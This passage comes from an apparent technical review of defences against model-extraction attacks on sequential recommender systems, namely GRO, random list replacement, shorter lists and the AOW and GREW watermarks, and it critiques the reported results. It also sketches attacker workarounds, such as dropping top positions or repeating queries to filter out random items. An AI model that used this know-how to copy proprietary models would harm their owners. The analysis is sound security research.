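| Beauty | 0.42 | 0.45 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 11.74 | 11.06 |

On MovieLens-1M, GRO removed 29% of the hits in first place, 10% of those in the top ten and 3% of those in the top 100. The loss is concentrated at the top of the list, as one would expect if GRO mainly pushes a few wrong items upwards. Zhang, Long and colleagues argue that any such loss can be costly for a commercial service.

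The Steam figures are hard to reconcile with the original paper. Shuffling 100 items puts the hidden item in the top ten for only a tenth of the users who had it on their list, or about 4.4% of all users. GRO kept this figure at 19.9%, so it should have beaten shuffling easily, but in the paper it lost by a small margin. The original comparison may have used the hit ratio over the whole list, which shuffling doesn't change, but the paper reports the same pattern for NDCG, which shuffling does reduce. Different values of $\lambda$ could also contribute to the discrepancy.

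Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found no clear relation between the value and the result. They give the best values as 0.1 for MovieLens-1M, 1 for MovieLens-20M and 0.001 for Steam. A few sentences later they instead give 0.1 for MovieLens-20M and 0.01 for Steam, and suggest that the best value may vary with the size of the swap loss. An owner would have to train the recommender several times and attack each version to find a good value.

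### Attacks that GRO has not faced

GRO's stand-in and the surrogates in its experiments minimise the same pairwise loss. Newer attacks, such as Sim4Rec by Wang, Su and colleagues and the one by Zhang, Li and colleagues, use other losses. The graph-convolution surrogates of Wang, Song and colleagues also differ from both architectures in GRO's tests. If the owner gave the stand-in one of the newer losses, $A'$ would still repeat itself as long as the loss depended on the swap matrix only through the stand-in's scores, because each row of the gradient would still be one number times the same scores.

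The attacker's choice of histories may matter more. When an attacker builds histories from the target's own lists, items that GRO has wrongly promoted can enter those histories and distort later lists. This might explain why changing a few positions harms a surrogate so much, though nobody has tested it. Histories of random items would not pick up these errors, and in experiments by Zhao and colleagues they often produced closer copies than the method GRO was tested against. Zhao and colleagues describe GRO as effective but did not test it against LLM4MEA.

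Research on classifiers gives another reason for doubt. GRO's stand-in learns from the owner's training data, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected that trained stand-ins had worked badly for MAD because they learned from the same kind of data. The owner of a recommender could instead use a known attack to generate artificial histories and train the stand-in on those, which would at least be closer to what an attacker sends.

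None of the experiments includes an attacker who knows about GRO. If the false items cluster at the top, that attacker could drop the first few positions from every list and train on the rest. They could also look for items that appear near the top for many unrelated histories. How well either method works depends on how GRO's lists differ from honest ones, which the paper does not describe.

### Replacing a tenth of the list at random

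Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler defence, which replaces 10% of the items in each list with random items from the catalogue. It needs no training or stand-in. They tested it on a NARM recommender for the Beauty dataset, with lists of 100 items and surrogates of the same architecture. The table shows percentages.

| How the attacker builds histories | Agreement@10, no defence | With replacement | Surrogate's hit ratio@10, no defence | With replacement |
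|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 62.6 | 35.6 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Yue and colleagues (SR-DFME) | 32.1 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| LLM4MEA | 63.9 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 39.7 |

The defence clearly weakened the two stronger attacks but had no effect on the third, by Yue and colleagues, possibly because that attack covers the catalogue poorly. When it picks its next item from a list that is 10% random, about a tenth of its picks are random, and the wider coverage may make up for the false answers. Even with the defence in place, LLM4MEA's copy agreed with the target more often than the older attack's copy did without it.

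Zhao and colleagues say that the replacement affects recommendations only slightly, but they give no figures for the target. If every position is equally likely to be replaced, an item that the user wants disappears from the list 10% of the time, so every hit ratio falls by about a tenth. On MovieLens-1M, GRO reduced the top-ten hit ratio by about the same proportion and the top-one hit ratio by about three times as much. The two defences have not been tested against the same attack on the same data, so it is unclear which gives more protection for that loss in hit ratio.

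Random replacement also has a weakness that Zhao and colleagues did not test. If the owner draws new random items for every answer, an attacker can send each history three times and keep the items that appear in at least two of the lists. This keeps 97% of the true items and hardly any false ones, because random draws from a catalogue of 54,542 products rarely repeat. The owner can prevent this by always returning the same altered list for the same history, as ModelGuard-S does for classifiers by storing its answers. The attacker would then have to change the history slightly each time, which also changes some of the true recommendations.

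### Returning fewer items

A shorter list gives the attacker less to learn from without making any recommendation wrong. In the pairwise loss, a list of 100 items supplies 199 comparisons: 99 between neighbours and 100 with unlisted items. A list of ten supplies 19. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer lists produce better surrogates.

A short list also limits attackers who build histories out of the target's lists. They can choose only from the ten items they see, so their histories will probably cover less of the catalogue. Attackers who send random histories don't have this problem.

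An attacker can recover some of the information missing from a shorter list by sending more queries, as with a classifier that returns only its top label. Zhao and colleagues did not test how many additional histories this would take. The limit on list length also has to apply to everything an account can see. If a shop shows ten products but loads ten more whenever the user scrolls down, an attacker can still collect all 100.

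GRO's errors seem to be concentrated at the top of the list, so combining GRO with a short list of ten items would remove mostly correct recommendations and keep the wrong ones. All published tests of GRO use lists of 100 items.

### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner builds into a model and later looks for in a suspected copy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues dismissed watermarking as a primary defence because it cannot stop anyone from stealing the model. Later in 2024, the same researchers and a fifth colleague proposed a watermark for recommenders, arguing that GRO reduces accuracy too much.

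Autoregressive Out-of-distribution Watermarking (AOW) trains the recommender to memorise a sequence of items that no normal model would predict. To build the sequence, the owner starts with a single item, scores the catalogue with an ordinary version of the recommender, picks the next item at random from the 100 with the lowest scores, and repeats. The owner then adds many copies of the sequence to the training data (one for every ten users in the main tests) and trains the final model. To check a suspected copy of the model, the owner sends it the beginning of the sequence and sees whether the next item appears in the recommendations.

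Zhang, Long and colleagues extracted watermarked Bert4Rec models with 3,000 artificial histories. A five-item watermark sequence lets the owner test four predictions. The copies placed all four items in their top ten on MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M and Steam, and three of the four on Beauty. A model that ranked the 3,416 films of MovieLens-1M at random would have about a one in 14 billion chance of four such hits. The share of hits was lower for longer sequences, falling to 11% on MovieLens-1M and zero on Beauty with 20 items.

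*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* proposes a method, GREW, that spreads the evidence over ordinary recommendations. A secret key divides the catalogue into "green" and "red" items, with a different division for each history and similar items usually sharing a colour. During training, GREW slightly raises the scores of green items that are already close to the top of the list, and raises them more when the model is unsure. The owner later collects lists from a suspected copy, recreates the divisions with the key, and counts the green items. With an expected share $\gamma$ and an observed share $\hat p$ among $N$ recommended items, the test statistic is

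$$Z = \frac{\hat p - \gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/N}}$$

If a third of the items are expected to be green and 400 out of 1,000 are, $Z$ is 4.5, above GREW's threshold of 4 for claiming ownership.

On MovieLens-1M, the watermark raised the green share in a SASRec recommender's top 20 from 33.9% to 58.7%, for a $Z$ of 182. After extraction the signal was far weaker, with a $Z$ of 6.5 for a SASRec copy and 5.1 for a BERT4Rec copy. Both are above the threshold, but so is the original model without a watermark. Its 33.9% share, over the 120,800 recommendations in that test, gives a $Z$ of about 4.4 when the expected share is one third, which is enough to wrongly accuse its owner of theft. The published score of 182 matches a comparison with the unwatermarked model instead of the nominal share. That avoids the error in an experiment, but an owner who suspects a competitor has no version of the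 competitor's model without the watermark to compare with.

The paper reports that GREW survives extraction much better than AOW, with 96% against 26% for BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, but the two numbers measure different things. GREW's number is one minus the probability of a false alarm, while AOW's matches the share of watermark items that the copy ranked first. The copy still ranked AOW's items in its top ten every time.

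GREW also made copying slightly harder. Agreement@10 between target and surrogate fell from 0.42 to 0.33 for SASRec and from 0.50 to 0.42 for BERT4Rec. But the BERT4Rec surrogate's hit ratio@10 rose from 0.75 to 0.77, so a thief who wanted a working recommender would have been no worse off.

Either watermark is useful only if the owner can query the suspected copy, for example when a competitor uses it to run a public service. Neither helps against an attacker who keeps the copy on a private machine and uses it to work out how to promote a product on the original service.
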